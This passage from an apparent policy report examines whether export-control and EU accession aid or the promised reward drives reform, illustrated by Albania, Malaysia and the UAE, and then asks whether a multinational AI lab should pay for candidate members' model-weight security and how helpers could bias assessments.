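A project can carry out many activities and still achieve nothing if the government does not want the reform. In Bulgaria, a project to modernise the tax administration organised numerous activities without any concrete effect. The evaluators expected little more from it because time was running out and the government lacked commitment. Elsewhere, a new minister sometimes had other priorities.

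The 2004 evaluators also warned that projects could leave impressive new structures "on very shaky foundations" if the rest of the civil service was not reformed. They wanted every Twinning project to examine such weaknesses and propose remedies. The idea is sensible, but an adviser sent to improve a licensing office can do little about low pay or political appointments across government. The evaluators also suggested sending more senior officials from member states, who could speak to ministers as equals.

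Pressure from the EU depended partly on how far a country had come towards membership. The European Court of Auditors' *Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* found that progress was limited in what is now North Macedonia, and that the Commission had much less influence over sensitive reforms because accession negotiations had not begun. The auditors recommended that the Commission concentrate its aid on a ranked list of priorities.

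The European Court of Auditors' *EU support for Montenegro* (2016) found that the aid had too little impact, even though the country was already negotiating to join the EU. It recommends that the Commission require national authorities to commit to using what projects produce, and consider whether they have kept that commitment when it decides where to spend next. For a licensing office, that could mean checking whether officials still use the classification procedure an adviser left behind before paying for another one.

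## Is it the aid or the reward that changes a state?

All twelve countries that had graduated from EXBS by 2007 were also joining the European Union, so the same ministries were receiving American training and European money while preparing for possible membership. Any of the three influences could have caused an improvement in Estonia's licensing office, for example.

As a rough comparison, none of the roughly 44 other partners that received EXBS money between 2003 and 2006 had graduated by then. Training and equipment were evidently not enough on their own, at least over those few years. But the twelve also had EU aid and were generally richer, and the State Department may have taken EU membership itself as a sign that a country no longer needed help.

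### What comparison would separate them?

To separate the effect of aid from that of the reward, a researcher would need to compare states that received aid without expecting a large reward with states that expected the reward but received no aid. The states would also have to be similar in other ways, such as income and the quality of their civil service.

| | EU membership in view | No membership in view |
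|---|---|---|
| Aid | The twelve EXBS graduates | Jordan, Kazakhstan, Laos |
| Little or no aid | Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995 | Poor states outside the donors' programmes |

Austria, Finland and Sweden, in the bottom left of the table, had rich and experienced administrations before they applied, so their success doesn't show whether Moldova could manage without help. The EU sensibly offers aid to every poor candidate, so there is no unaided poor candidate to study.

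The timing of reform can help a little in judging whether the aid or the reward matters more. If the reward matters most, reform should speed up when membership becomes more likely, even if the aid budget stays the same, whereas it should speed up when the advisers arrive if aid matters most.

A cleaner test would compare customs posts within one country, since they all have the same prospect of EU membership. Donors could train a randomly chosen half of the posts a year before the others, then send disguised test shipments through all of them. Any large difference between the two groups would probably come from the training. But this test would only measure skill at the border, not whether the government would have passed its export-control law without help.

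### Two accounts of compliance

In *Governance by conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier studied how EU rules spread through Central and Eastern Europe. In their model, a government adopts a rule when it values the reward more than what it would lose at home by complying. The loss is often political, because a minister who starts requiring export licences for machine tools may anger a large employer. They expected the EU to have most influence when its conditions were clear, its promises and threats were credible, the reward was large and close, and few powerful people in the country stood to lose.

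Credibility depends on both the chance of admission with the reform (p) and the chance without it (q). If B is the value of membership to the government and C is the value of what it gives up by reforming, the reform is worth making when (p − q) × B is greater than C.

Suppose a government values membership at 100 and the burden of reform at 20. If it puts its chances of joining at 30% with the reform and 20% without it, the expected gain is only 10, so it will refuse. If the chance with the reform rises to 60%, the expected gain is 40, and the government will go ahead with no extra aid. A government that expects to get in anyway has no reason to reform, and neither does one that expects a veto whatever it does. Today's candidates have reason to worry about vetoes. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, expects the need for unanimity at each major stage to keep slowing Montenegro, Albania, Ukraine and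 Moldova.

In this account, aid mainly lowers the cost of meeting the standards. If donors pay for the lawyers and scanners, a government that was close to agreeing may agree. Aid does much less if the main obstacle is a quarrel with a state-owned arms company.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes assumed that governments generally mean to keep their agreements. When governments fail, it is usually because the rules are unclear, the state lacks the capacity to carry them out, or change takes time. Clearer rules, technical help and patience should therefore work better than punishment. Political scientists call this the managerial school.

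Resolution 1540 partly fits this description, since its terms are vague and many of the states it binds are poor. But most governments neither negotiated nor signed it, so there is less reason to assume they want to comply. Capacity is also partly a choice, since a government that lacks even a few licensing officers may still be able to hire hundreds of tax inspectors.

The experience of EU trainers fits the incentive account fairly well. Michel and Lehofer considered the duty to adopt the acquis a strong incentive for candidates. Among other countries, they found it hard to say why some had built control systems and others had not. Laos is a better case for the managerial school, because it adopted its first dual-use trade law in 2023, during an EU project, with no prospect of joining the Union. But Laos may also have been motivated partly by better access to foreign technology.

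### What do the statistical studies show?

Resolution 1540 binds every state, so researchers can use it to compare candidates with everyone else. A doctoral dissertation, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), covers all UN members from 2006 to 2015. Worldwide, states had carried out fewer than half of their obligations. The dissertation's regressions across countries and years support factors from both accounts. States with more economic capacity tended to meet more of their obligations, as did those that received foreign aid, showed political will or belonged to a supplier group.

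The link with foreign aid is encouraging for donors, but it doesn't show that aid caused the improvement. Donors prefer cooperative governments, which are more likely to carry out the resolution even without aid. The dissertation recommends combining the two approaches, which would include withholding promised benefits from states that make no progress.

Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, asked whether states that respect the law at home also carry out Resolution 1540. He used 0-to-100 scores for 2012 and 2014 from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and had full data for 115 states. He measured the rule of law with a World Bank indicator, rescaled to roughly 0 to 5.

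Conroy had already run a similar analysis in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors* (2016) with a different measure, the share of a country's money that people keep in savings and similar assets instead of cash and current accounts. The idea is that people leave money in banks if they trust the courts to enforce contracts. The table shows how many points each factor added to a state's score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

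| Factor | 2016 paper | 2017 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law (different measures) | 4.4 (−7.5 to 16.4) | 9.3 (6.6 to 11.9) |
| Political competition | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.52) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.19) |
| Average score of the region | 1.11 (0.99 to 1.23) | 0.89 (0.78 to 1.01) |
| Share of variation explained | 61% | 64% |

In the dissertation, each additional point on the rule-of-law scale was associated with an implementation score about nine points higher. That is a fairly large effect, but the earlier paper found no clear effect, so the result depends on how one measures the rule of law. Political competition had a clear effect only in the earlier paper.

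The regional average used for each state includes that state's own score, so these figures don't establish Conroy's conclusion that states tend to follow their neighbours.

Regressing scores on group averages of the same scores pushes the result towards 1, whether or not neighbours influence one another. Both of Conroy's figures are close to 1. The same problem inflates the share of variation that his equations appear to explain.

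His equation also predicts individual countries' scores poorly. For 2014, it predicts about 64 for Malaysia, which scored 40, and about 33 for South Africa, which scored 100. Part of the problem is the scores themselves. Laos also scored 40, nine years before it had a law on dual-use trade, even though Malaysia had passed a comprehensive one in 2010. Conroy included no measure of aid or of outside rewards, so his results can't be used to decide between the two accounts.

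Klomp (2022), in *Shaping strategic arms trade controls*, combined more than sixty indicators into separate scores for arms-trade laws and their enforcement. He used Bayesian model averaging, which tries many combinations of possible causes and gives more weight to those that fit the data well. Economic factors mainly explained whether states adopted these laws, while political factors were more closely linked to enforcement. If dual-use controls work the same way, a promise of better trade could persuade a government to pass a statute without making it more willing to prosecute exporters.

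Counting laws can make performance look better than it is. According to Shirazyan's *Building a Universal Counter-Proliferation Regime*, states have reported an average of more than 145 measures each under Resolution 1540. But after 52 interviews and her own fieldwork, she judged the system's performance weak.

### Albania

Albania has had years of help from the EU and the United States, including IPA money, Twinning and EXBS training. Yet in October 2024 it had not opened any negotiating chapters. By 17 November 2025 it had opened all 33, according to Albania's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs.

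Training doesn't easily explain that sudden change, because it had been going on for much longer. The reward had become more credible, because EU governments became more interested in enlargement after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But those governments also decide when to open chapters, so the speed partly reflects their change of mind. The EU's facility for the Western Balkans also started in 2024, so aid and reward again came at the same time.

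In May 2026 the EU confirmed that Albania had met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law, and on 14 July the two sides provisionally closed three chapters, including Chapter 30 on external relations (Council of the EU). The May decision made the closures possible, according to European Western Balkans' *Conclusion of the "Super Tuesday"* (2026).

Chapter 30 includes dual-use exports, but its closure is weak evidence that Albania controls them well. In *COREPER Gives Green Light for the Closure of Negotiations*, the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency attributed the closure to the country having aligned its international agreements with EU trade policy and its positions with EU foreign policy. A foreign ministry can do much of that with a few diplomats and lawyers, without any change at the licensing office.

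### Malaysia

Malaysia had no membership to gain. In 2004 investigators revealed that a factory near Kuala Lumpur had made centrifuge parts for A. Q. Khan's network. American aid followed, and by 2007 Malaysia had a draft export-control law and had sent officials to Washington for a licensing course. But it had no comprehensive law until the Strategic Trade Act of 2010.

Malaysia saw little security benefit in export controls and feared they would hurt its trade. It seems to have reconsidered because of the promise of political and economic benefits, especially from the United States, and a change of leadership. Najib Razak became prime minister in April 2009 and wanted closer relations with the United States. A year later he met President Obama at a nuclear security summit in Washington.

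The timing supports the incentive explanation, since several years of aid had not produced a law. But the aid probably still helped, because when Najib's government decided to act, it already had a draft and some officials who understood licensing.

Malaysia used the Act again on 14 July 2025 to introduce controls on advanced AI chips. Outsiders were worried that traders were using the country to get around American export controls. The trade ministry did not need a new statute to respond, because the 2010 Act already contained a catch-all control. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must give 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction. The ministry then decides whether to require a permit, and an applicant must show a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin.

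The ministry largely copied its list of chips from the American rules, but the condition about weapons of mass destruction leaves a large gap. Under the directive, a trader who sends chips to a Chinese technology company for an ordinary AI service may not have to notify anyone. Malaysia notified the WTO (2026) of the measure in July 2026 as a licensing requirement in force. The notification gives no figures for permits refused.

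### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates can afford to buy equipment and hire specialists. It received American export-control aid in the early 2000s and drafted a law, but the reward on offer today is worth much more than any training budget. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a plan for a huge cluster of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, and those data centres need American chips.

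The two governments discussed export controls again in March 2026. The United States promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Washington also acknowledged progress by G42, an Emirati AI company, on a "Regulated Technology Environment" that was already operating.

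On 10 July the US Commerce Department moved the Emirates into a more favourable group of countries for export licensing. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that only approved recipients can get advanced AI chips without a licence. They include Emirati government agencies, local subsidiaries of certain American cloud companies and two Emirati AI companies. The two companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" or obtain a new one. The department has not defined what becoming a US company means.

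Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies had already improved their physical security, cybersecurity and checks against diversion to meet the terms of earlier American approvals. They had to meet those terms to get the technology, so this is fairly good evidence for the incentive account. The State Department's new training project for the Gulf was not due to start until October, almost three months after the upgrade.

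Besides security, the Commerce Department cited the Emirates' status as a Major Defense Partner, which the United States had granted in 2024, as a reason for the upgrade. If a government can get better treatment through its alliances, or a company by changing its nationality, better controls add less to its chances. In the formula, q rises and the incentive to reform weakens.

The American approach does have one advantage over EU membership in that its reward can expire. A company that wants its approval renewed has a reason to maintain its security, whereas a new EU member has already received the main reward.

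### When is aid likely to matter?

Aid is most likely to matter when a government wants the result but lacks the means to achieve it. Moldova and Ukraine probably fit this description best today. Both have a strong reason to meet EU standards but too few specialists for the work, so an experienced licensing officer from another country could help them considerably. Such aid would matter less to the United Arab Emirates, which could hire the same person itself.

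It is harder to tell whether a government wants the result. Asking for a free seminar takes almost no effort, so a request is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if the government pays for new licensing posts from its own budget or presses ahead with a law over exporters' objections. Even then, the trade ministry may want controls that the finance ministry won't pay for.

Malaysia's experience suggests that donors need not always wait for such a sign. Helping a reluctant government draft a law and train a few officials is cheap, and the work may be useful after a change of minister, although the trained officials may have left by then. It makes more sense to hold back resident advisers and expensive scanners until the government has committed its own staff. Prosecutions are likely to need a continuing reward as well, because each new case can give ministers another reason not to act.

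## Should a joint AI lab pay for its candidates' security?

The answer depends mainly on what a new member would hold. If every member kept a copy of the model weights, a thief would need to steal only the worst-guarded copy, so the others would have good reason to help the member with the weakest security. But a site that could keep out a major intelligence service would cost far more than candidates usually receive in aid.

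No joint AI lab is operating yet, but on 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched a project for one in Paris. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private venture. The lab will be a non-profit with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion and its start in the second quarter of 2027. Nobody has yet had to decide whether a state is secure enough to join such a lab, so the arguments about security aid rest on precedent and reasoning.

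### What the proposals say about new members

People who propose joint AI labs have written more about how to guard model weights than about how a new member would learn to guard them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single "highly secure" institution, supported by its member states, be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A theft would do more damage under such a monopoly because the thief would gain something every member had agreed not to build alone.

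The most detailed recent plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded to own a shared satellite network. Its earlier paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), argued that Intelsat was a better precedent than CERN because people would probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

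The plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The five English-speaking countries already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Other governments could join by buying equity and agreeing to the rules. Forethought acknowledges that more participants could make information security harder than in a purely American project. It wants the models to withstand cyberattacks by states, but it sets no security test for applicants and offers no help in passing one. Members could reject an applicant by a two-thirds vote, and might do so over security, but there are no published criteria for that decision.

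*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed a lab for "bridge powers", countries with talented researchers and some computing power but too little to compete alone with the United States or China. The lab would have a few core facilities, but not one for every member state. Countries could take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner, with national security risks taken into account. The paper did not set a security standard for any level or propose aid to help countries reach one.

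Other designs start with states that already trust one another. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, from a European think tank, would give control to the member countries, which at first would be those of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. This group is still uneven, since it includes both Norway and Bulgaria. The think tank considers in-house work essential to managing security, which suggests one institution with its own staff and buildings. A looser network might need less protection. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes one called ICAIN, which is meant to pool computing power, data and talent across countries. It need not have any shared model weights to guard.

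Brundage argued in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a CERN for AI had a low "policy readiness level" because no detailed plan answered doubts about feasibility and national incentives. The newer plans fill some of that gap, but they don't explain how a state that is willing to join but lacks adequate security would qualify.

### What it takes to protect the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI systems, based largely on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before, and includes the measures from all earlier levels.

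| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights harder to copy, monitoring for disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
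| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The limits on outgoing data work because the weights are large. Suppose they fill two terabytes and the only connection out of the room carries 100 kilobytes a second. A thief would need about 230 days to copy them, but the connection could still carry plenty of written answers. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

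They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen. If six members shared 30 places equally, each would get five, which might disappoint a government that had joined to give its researchers experience with the best models.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard intended to let AI companies reach it by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It requires AI chips with security features that take years to develop, and an isolated area for the weights inside a single building. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private employers can vet staff well enough without a government's help. A joint lab would have an advantage here because its members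 are governments, but only if each of them can vet people properly.

AI companies themselves seem to fall short of the highest security levels. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, with a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a post on the blog attacksurfaceai, put them at roughly SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, and the companies may have improved since. Still, the estimates suggest that a lab's wealthy founders could fail a strict test they had set for candidates.

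The top level is also extremely expensive. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would need "tens of billions" in funding, many times what IPA provides for all the EU's candidates in a year. Even the lab in CFG's *CERN for AI*, with a computing budget of €30–35 billion over three years, could hardly afford a separate SL5 site for each member.

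The lower levels are much more affordable. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of established good practice, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and outside reviews. Aid of the usual size could probably help a candidate's research ministry reach SL2, and perhaps SL3 if the government hired good security staff.

Members would also have to protect what their researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Unlike weights, these are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass on a valuable one in a brief conversation. Protecting them from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel.

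### A hypothetical lab with six members

Suppose a lab has five members, each with a copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in any year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a given year is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

A sixth member then joins with weaker security and a 10% yearly chance of theft. The lab's risk rises to 1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.90), or 14.4%. If aid cuts the new member's risk to 2%, the lab's risk falls to 6.8%.

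| Members holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| Six, without aid | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| Six, with aid | 6.8% | 29.7% |

Aid removes about four-fifths of the risk that the sixth member adds. Spending the money on the original five would reduce the total risk much less. Even if it halved each member's risk to 0.5%, the total with an unaided sixth member would still be 12.2%. But the lab is safest if it doesn't give the sixth member a copy.

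The thefts might not be independent, because members would probably use similar chips and software, and one flaw could expose several copies at once. However the thefts are connected, the chance of at least one can't be lower than the risk at the weakest member or higher than the sum of all the members' risks. That chance is therefore between 10% and 15% without aid and between 2% and 7% with it, so aid would help whether or not the thefts are independent, if it really cut the sixth member's risk to 2%.

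But the aid might not work that well. In the Western Balkans, only about half of the EU projects that auditors examined had lasting results. If the aid in this example had a 50% chance of working and otherwise achieved nothing, the lab's average risk would be 10.6%.

The calculation also assumes that attackers choose targets at random. A capable intelligence service would study all six members and choose the easiest target, so the weak member's risk might be well above 10%. If aid strengthened that member, attackers might turn to another. The calculation also counts the theft of old weights as equal to the theft of the newest, and it leaves out the years before aid takes effect and the value of the money, researchers or chips that a sixth member might bring.

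### Reasons for the other members to pay

A weak member has too little reason to pay for its own security because most of the benefit goes to others. Nevo makes a similar argument about AI companies, which bear only part of the harm if someone compromises their systems. For example, a foreign government could plant a hidden weakness in a company's model and exploit it in a future war, without reducing the company's peacetime profits.

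Suppose a theft would cost the six members of the hypothetical lab €10 billion, shared equally. Cutting the yearly risk from 14.4% to 6.8% would be worth about €760 million a year to the group, but only about €127 million to the sixth member. If the necessary security cost €300 million a year, the sixth member would refuse to pay for it alone, even though the group would gain more than twice that amount.

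The others could keep the risk at 4.9% by rejecting the candidate, but this could defeat one purpose of a joint lab. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to use such a lab as an incentive for states to sign an agreement on AI safety. The incentive would not work on a government that could never meet the security standard.

Without aid, poorer states would probably have no realistic chance of full membership. Forethought admits that its nine founders are unrepresentative and that leaving out most of the world's population is unjust. Its plan would give other countries some benefits without full membership. It reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. This would provide some income, but 5% split equally among about 190 countries is less than 0.03% each, far too little to influence what the lab builds.

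Common training should also make it easier for members to work together. If an official in one country notices a suspicious login, she needs to know whom to warn in the other five and how much she may tell them. A document marked "secret" should receive the same protection in every country. These rules are much easier to teach before each country has built its own system.

But common equipment would create common weaknesses. RAND notes that well-resourced attackers look for flaws in widely used software because they can exploit each one against many targets. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require two encryption devices from different suppliers on connections between sites. A joint lab should probably standardise its procedures more than its products.

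### Objections to paying

Aid could encourage candidates to spend less of their own money on security. A finance minister who expects the lab to buy a secure network next year has little reason to buy one now. If the lab gave the most money to the candidates with the weakest security, it would also penalise those that had prepared early.

The lab could reduce this problem by basing aid on a country's income instead of the size of its security gap, and by counting recent spending towards the candidate's share of the cost. It would need a baseline assessment before announcing the aid. EXBS lacked baseline assessments for many of its early partners. Some governments would still wait, but they would gain less from it.

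Another objection is that teaching people how a system's defences work can help someone get past them. An official who learns which actions trigger an alarm might sell that information, or a hacker might steal her course notes. But much basic security guidance is already public. RAND published its recommendations for all five levels, so a foreign intelligence service would learn almost nothing new from a course on SL2. The lab could withhold the details of its own sites until after admission, then share them only with people who need them.

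In the hypothetical lab, leaks from the training would have to raise each original member's yearly risk from 1% to about 2.7% before aiding the sixth member became worse than admitting it without aid. A course on access logs seems unlikely to do that, but a tour of the building that holds the weights might.

Some candidates would receive training and then fail to qualify, and the lab could not take back what they had learned. This matters less for defensive skills. A rejected state with better-protected networks is probably a less useful target for someone trying to steal technology. The EU already trains export-control officials in dozens of countries that will never join it.

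Research knowledge is a more serious problem, because a visiting official could learn a valuable technique in casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole of any sensitive technique. A joint lab could apply this to training by holding courses away from its research buildings and staffing them with security specialists who know little about its models.

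The objection about political will is harder to answer. Donors can pay for investigators but can't make them refuse a clearance to a minister's nephew. The lab could wait to give aid until a candidate had passed a vetting law and funded the investigators' posts itself. It would also need someone other than the trainers to judge the result.

Funding may work better alongside penalties. In a study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that regulators used both rewards and penalties because they did not expect market forces to produce adequate protection. A lab could suspend access for any member that stopped vetting its staff. That threat would be credible only if the lab was willing to suspend large contributors as well as small newcomers.

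### Keep the weights at one site

The lab could also reduce the risk by making fewer copies. The table applies the same hypothetical figures to four arrangements.

| Arrangement with six members | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All six hold copies, and the sixth receives no aid | 14.4% |
| All six hold copies, and the sixth receives aid | 6.8% |
| Five hold copies, and the sixth only has access | 4.9% |
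| One shared site holds the only copy | 1.0% |

A single site would attract more attackers, but even if that tripled its risk to 3%, the lab would be safer than with five copies. RAND also recommends keeping weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems as early as SL2, and warns that a less secure extra copy can undo good security elsewhere. With one site, members could pool their money to protect it properly.

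The main difficulty is political, because the host country could seize the site. To guard against this, Forethought would place half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, with switches that would let any founder's leaders shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, it would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

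Splitting the weights would make stored copies very hard to steal. If the hypothetical lab's six members each held one part and a thief needed four, the yearly chance of theft would be about one in a million, even if the sixth member received no security aid. But the lab has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a sensible thief would attack the data centre where that happens.

A single site would not remove the need for aid altogether. Each member would still want to send researchers, any of whom could be a spy or a target of blackmail. A candidate that could not vet its own people would have to let another member vet them, or accept that they could work only on less sensitive projects.

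### Access without custody

A new member could use the model through a controlled connection without holding the weights. Its government would need secure terminals, vetted users and a record of who asked what. This arrangement would cost far less than a protected data centre and would be enough for many purposes, such as scientific research or improving public services.

It would not fully protect the model's abilities, because someone can copy some of them through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling models including Claude, GPT and Gemini on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how many questions one account can ask,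 but such a limit would be harder to apply to a member state whose universities had thousands of legitimate users.

A member without the weights would also depend on whoever controlled the connection. Abecassis and colleagues want a joint lab because foreign suppliers can restrict or cut off their services. Voting rights and a guaranteed share of computing time would offer some protection, but probably not in a serious dispute with the host country. Candidates may therefore see access without the weights as second-class membership, even if it meets their practical needs.

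### Loans, shared costs and aid after admission

Loans would discourage candidates from asking for equipment they didn't need. They would suit spending that is also useful at home, such as a vetting agency that serves the defence ministry as well as the lab. But a candidate would probably borrow too little for measures that mainly protect other members, and if the lab rejected the candidate, it would still have to repay the loan. Grants make more sense for the part of the spending that benefits other members.

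Cost-sharing fits that problem better. In the hypothetical lab, the sixth member receives one-sixth of the benefit. If it also paid one-sixth of the cost of a €300 million programme, it would spend €50 million a year for a benefit of about €127 million, so it would have good reason to agree. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could contribute in kind as well as in money. A poor candidate might provide a building or assign its own engineers, which would also show some commitment.

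Dividing the rest of the bill could still be difficult. If members paid in proportion to their equity under Forethought's plan, the United States would pay about half. American officials might reasonably ask why they should finance a candidate's police checks when they could refuse to give that country the weights.

Giving aid only after admission would keep the lab from training states that it later rejected, but states would become members before they were secure. The lab could deal with this by separating membership from access to sensitive material. A country might first join as a research partner, work on published data and receive help with vetting and networks. It would get access to the most capable models only after passing a test.

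Unlike EU accession, admitting new members with limited access would leave them with something to gain after joining, because the lab could keep raising or lowering their access. They might object to paying full contributions for limited access, so the lab would probably have to charge them less at first.

### What would be worth funding?

It would be hard to justify a separate high-security data centre for every new member.

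The case is stronger for a smaller package: help drafting a vetting law, training for investigators, secure terminals and an outside test of the network. The training might cost no more than a few EU Twinning projects, although the equipment would be extra. The candidate should pay for its permanent staff from the start, because the lab would need them long after the training ended.

A larger subsidy could make sense if a country had something the lab needed, such as plentiful electricity for a data centre. The lab should then treat the site as its own infrastructure and staff it with its own guards and security engineers. The host would still need good police and reliable vetting, but its small research ministry would not have to defend the weights against the world's best hackers.

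## Would helping candidates distort the judgement of them?

Helping candidates would probably distort the judgement of them if the same people gave the help and assessed the results. If a joint lab paid to improve a candidate's vetting office and then had to decide whether the office was good enough, it would have reasons to pass a candidate that an outside assessor would fail. But aid should also leave fewer weak candidates to catch, so a lab would need to know which effect is larger.

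### How a helper can misjudge

Accountants have thought hard about this problem because their firms both sell advice and audit the results. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the profession's international code of ethics, calls it a self-review threat, meaning the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work, by herself or a colleague, that her current judgement relies on. For example, she might write the feasibility study that supports buying a company and later decide how to account for the purchase.

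An adviser to a licensing office can end up in the same position. Suppose she wrote the office's procedure for classifying machine tools and two years later has to judge whether the staff classify them correctly. If they keep making mistakes, her procedure may be at fault, but she is unlikely to suspect it first.

A helper may also want the money to look well spent. An official who has spent €5 million on a candidate's networks would find it awkward to report that they are still insecure. Accountants treat this as self-interest. IESBA's *Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers* gives the example of an accountant who discovers a significant error in her own firm's earlier work.

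Friendship between advisers and officials is harder to regulate. IESBA lists long association with a client's decision-makers as a familiarity threat. A Twinning adviser may work beside her counterpart for two or three years, and she will know that he could lose his job over a bad report.

Even honest advisers can have their judgement distorted in these ways. The accountants' code also covers confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. An adviser who has watched an office improve may judge it by its progress, but the lab needs to know whether the office is safe now.

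Teaching to the test can mislead even an assessor with no connection to the candidate. If a helper knows that the assessor will ask to see 20 vetting files, she can help the agency prepare 20 excellent ones. The agency then passes even though its other files are as bad as before.

Even if a helper assesses a candidate fairly, others may not believe it. IESBA therefore requires auditors to be independent in mind and to appear independent to a reasonable and informed outsider. Members of a lab would be sharing secrets based on someone else's verdict. If the assessor had also spent the aid budget, a sceptical member could dismiss the verdict without reading it.

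### What helpers know that inspectors don't

Helpers can reply that they know the candidate far better than any inspector. A resident adviser spends about 400 working days in the office over two years, while an inspection team might spend ten. A candidate can hide bad practices during a short inspection but can hardly hide them from the adviser for two years. She knows whether officers share passwords when the manager is away, and whether the vetting agency drops cases that involve a minister's relatives.

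Officials may also tell a trainer things they would hide from an inspector. In its funding notice *Security & Strategic Trade Management Academy* (2023), the U.S. Department of State asked for a "non-threatening" setting where foreign officials could discuss their institutions' difficulties. A similar academy in Georgia keeps its sessions off the record so that participants can ask frank questions, according to the University of Georgia.

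Officials speak freely to trainers because nothing they say will count against them. If the trainers later became assessors, officials would have good reason to keep quiet, and the trainers would lose much of the knowledge that made them useful as assessors. The officials' candour is therefore mostly an argument for keeping the two roles separate.

Helpers do not always judge their own work favourably. People involved in the first Twinning projects put the success rate at only about 25%, and Michel, who had worked on the EU's export-control aid for years, called its results mixed. But neither judgement decided whether a country could join anything, and both might have been more favourable if they had.

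### The European Commission's two jobs

The same European Commission department helps candidates and reports on their readiness. Christian Danielsson, then its director-general, described its core tasks in an interview in *EU Pre-accession Aid* (2018), an issue of the European Court of Auditors' journal. He put helping countries meet the membership criteria first and monitoring their progress second. The Commission has since reorganised the department, but its successor still has both tasks.

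Helping candidates and then judging them looks like a clear case of self-review. Commission experts helped Montenegro fix its procurement law, and the Commission then advised the member states on whether Montenegro had met the benchmark. The EU's programme on arms exports went further, because the Council required the German licensing office to assess the countries it had trained.

All the member governments must agree to open or close a chapter, so the Commission does not decide alone. The governments read its reports, but they also have embassies in the candidate countries and their own reasons for doubt. Their veto protects the EU better against a lenient report than against a harsh one, because a government can block a candidate that the Commission has praised but would find it hard to promote one that the Commission has failed.

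Bettina Jakobsen, the member of the European Court of Auditors who led its audit of aid to Turkey, said in the same journal that the court gives no view on whether candidates meet the criteria, because admission is a political decision. The court does examine the aid, and Jakobsen said the Commission followed its recommendation and withheld a performance award from Turkey.

Jakobsen also admitted that the auditors write in "polite audit language", and that a careful reader of the Turkish report would see that things did not look good. Independence therefore doesn't guarantee a blunt report. The European Court of Auditors also has some contact with the candidates, since it offers traineeships to staff of their national audit offices.

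### Are the Commission's reports lenient?

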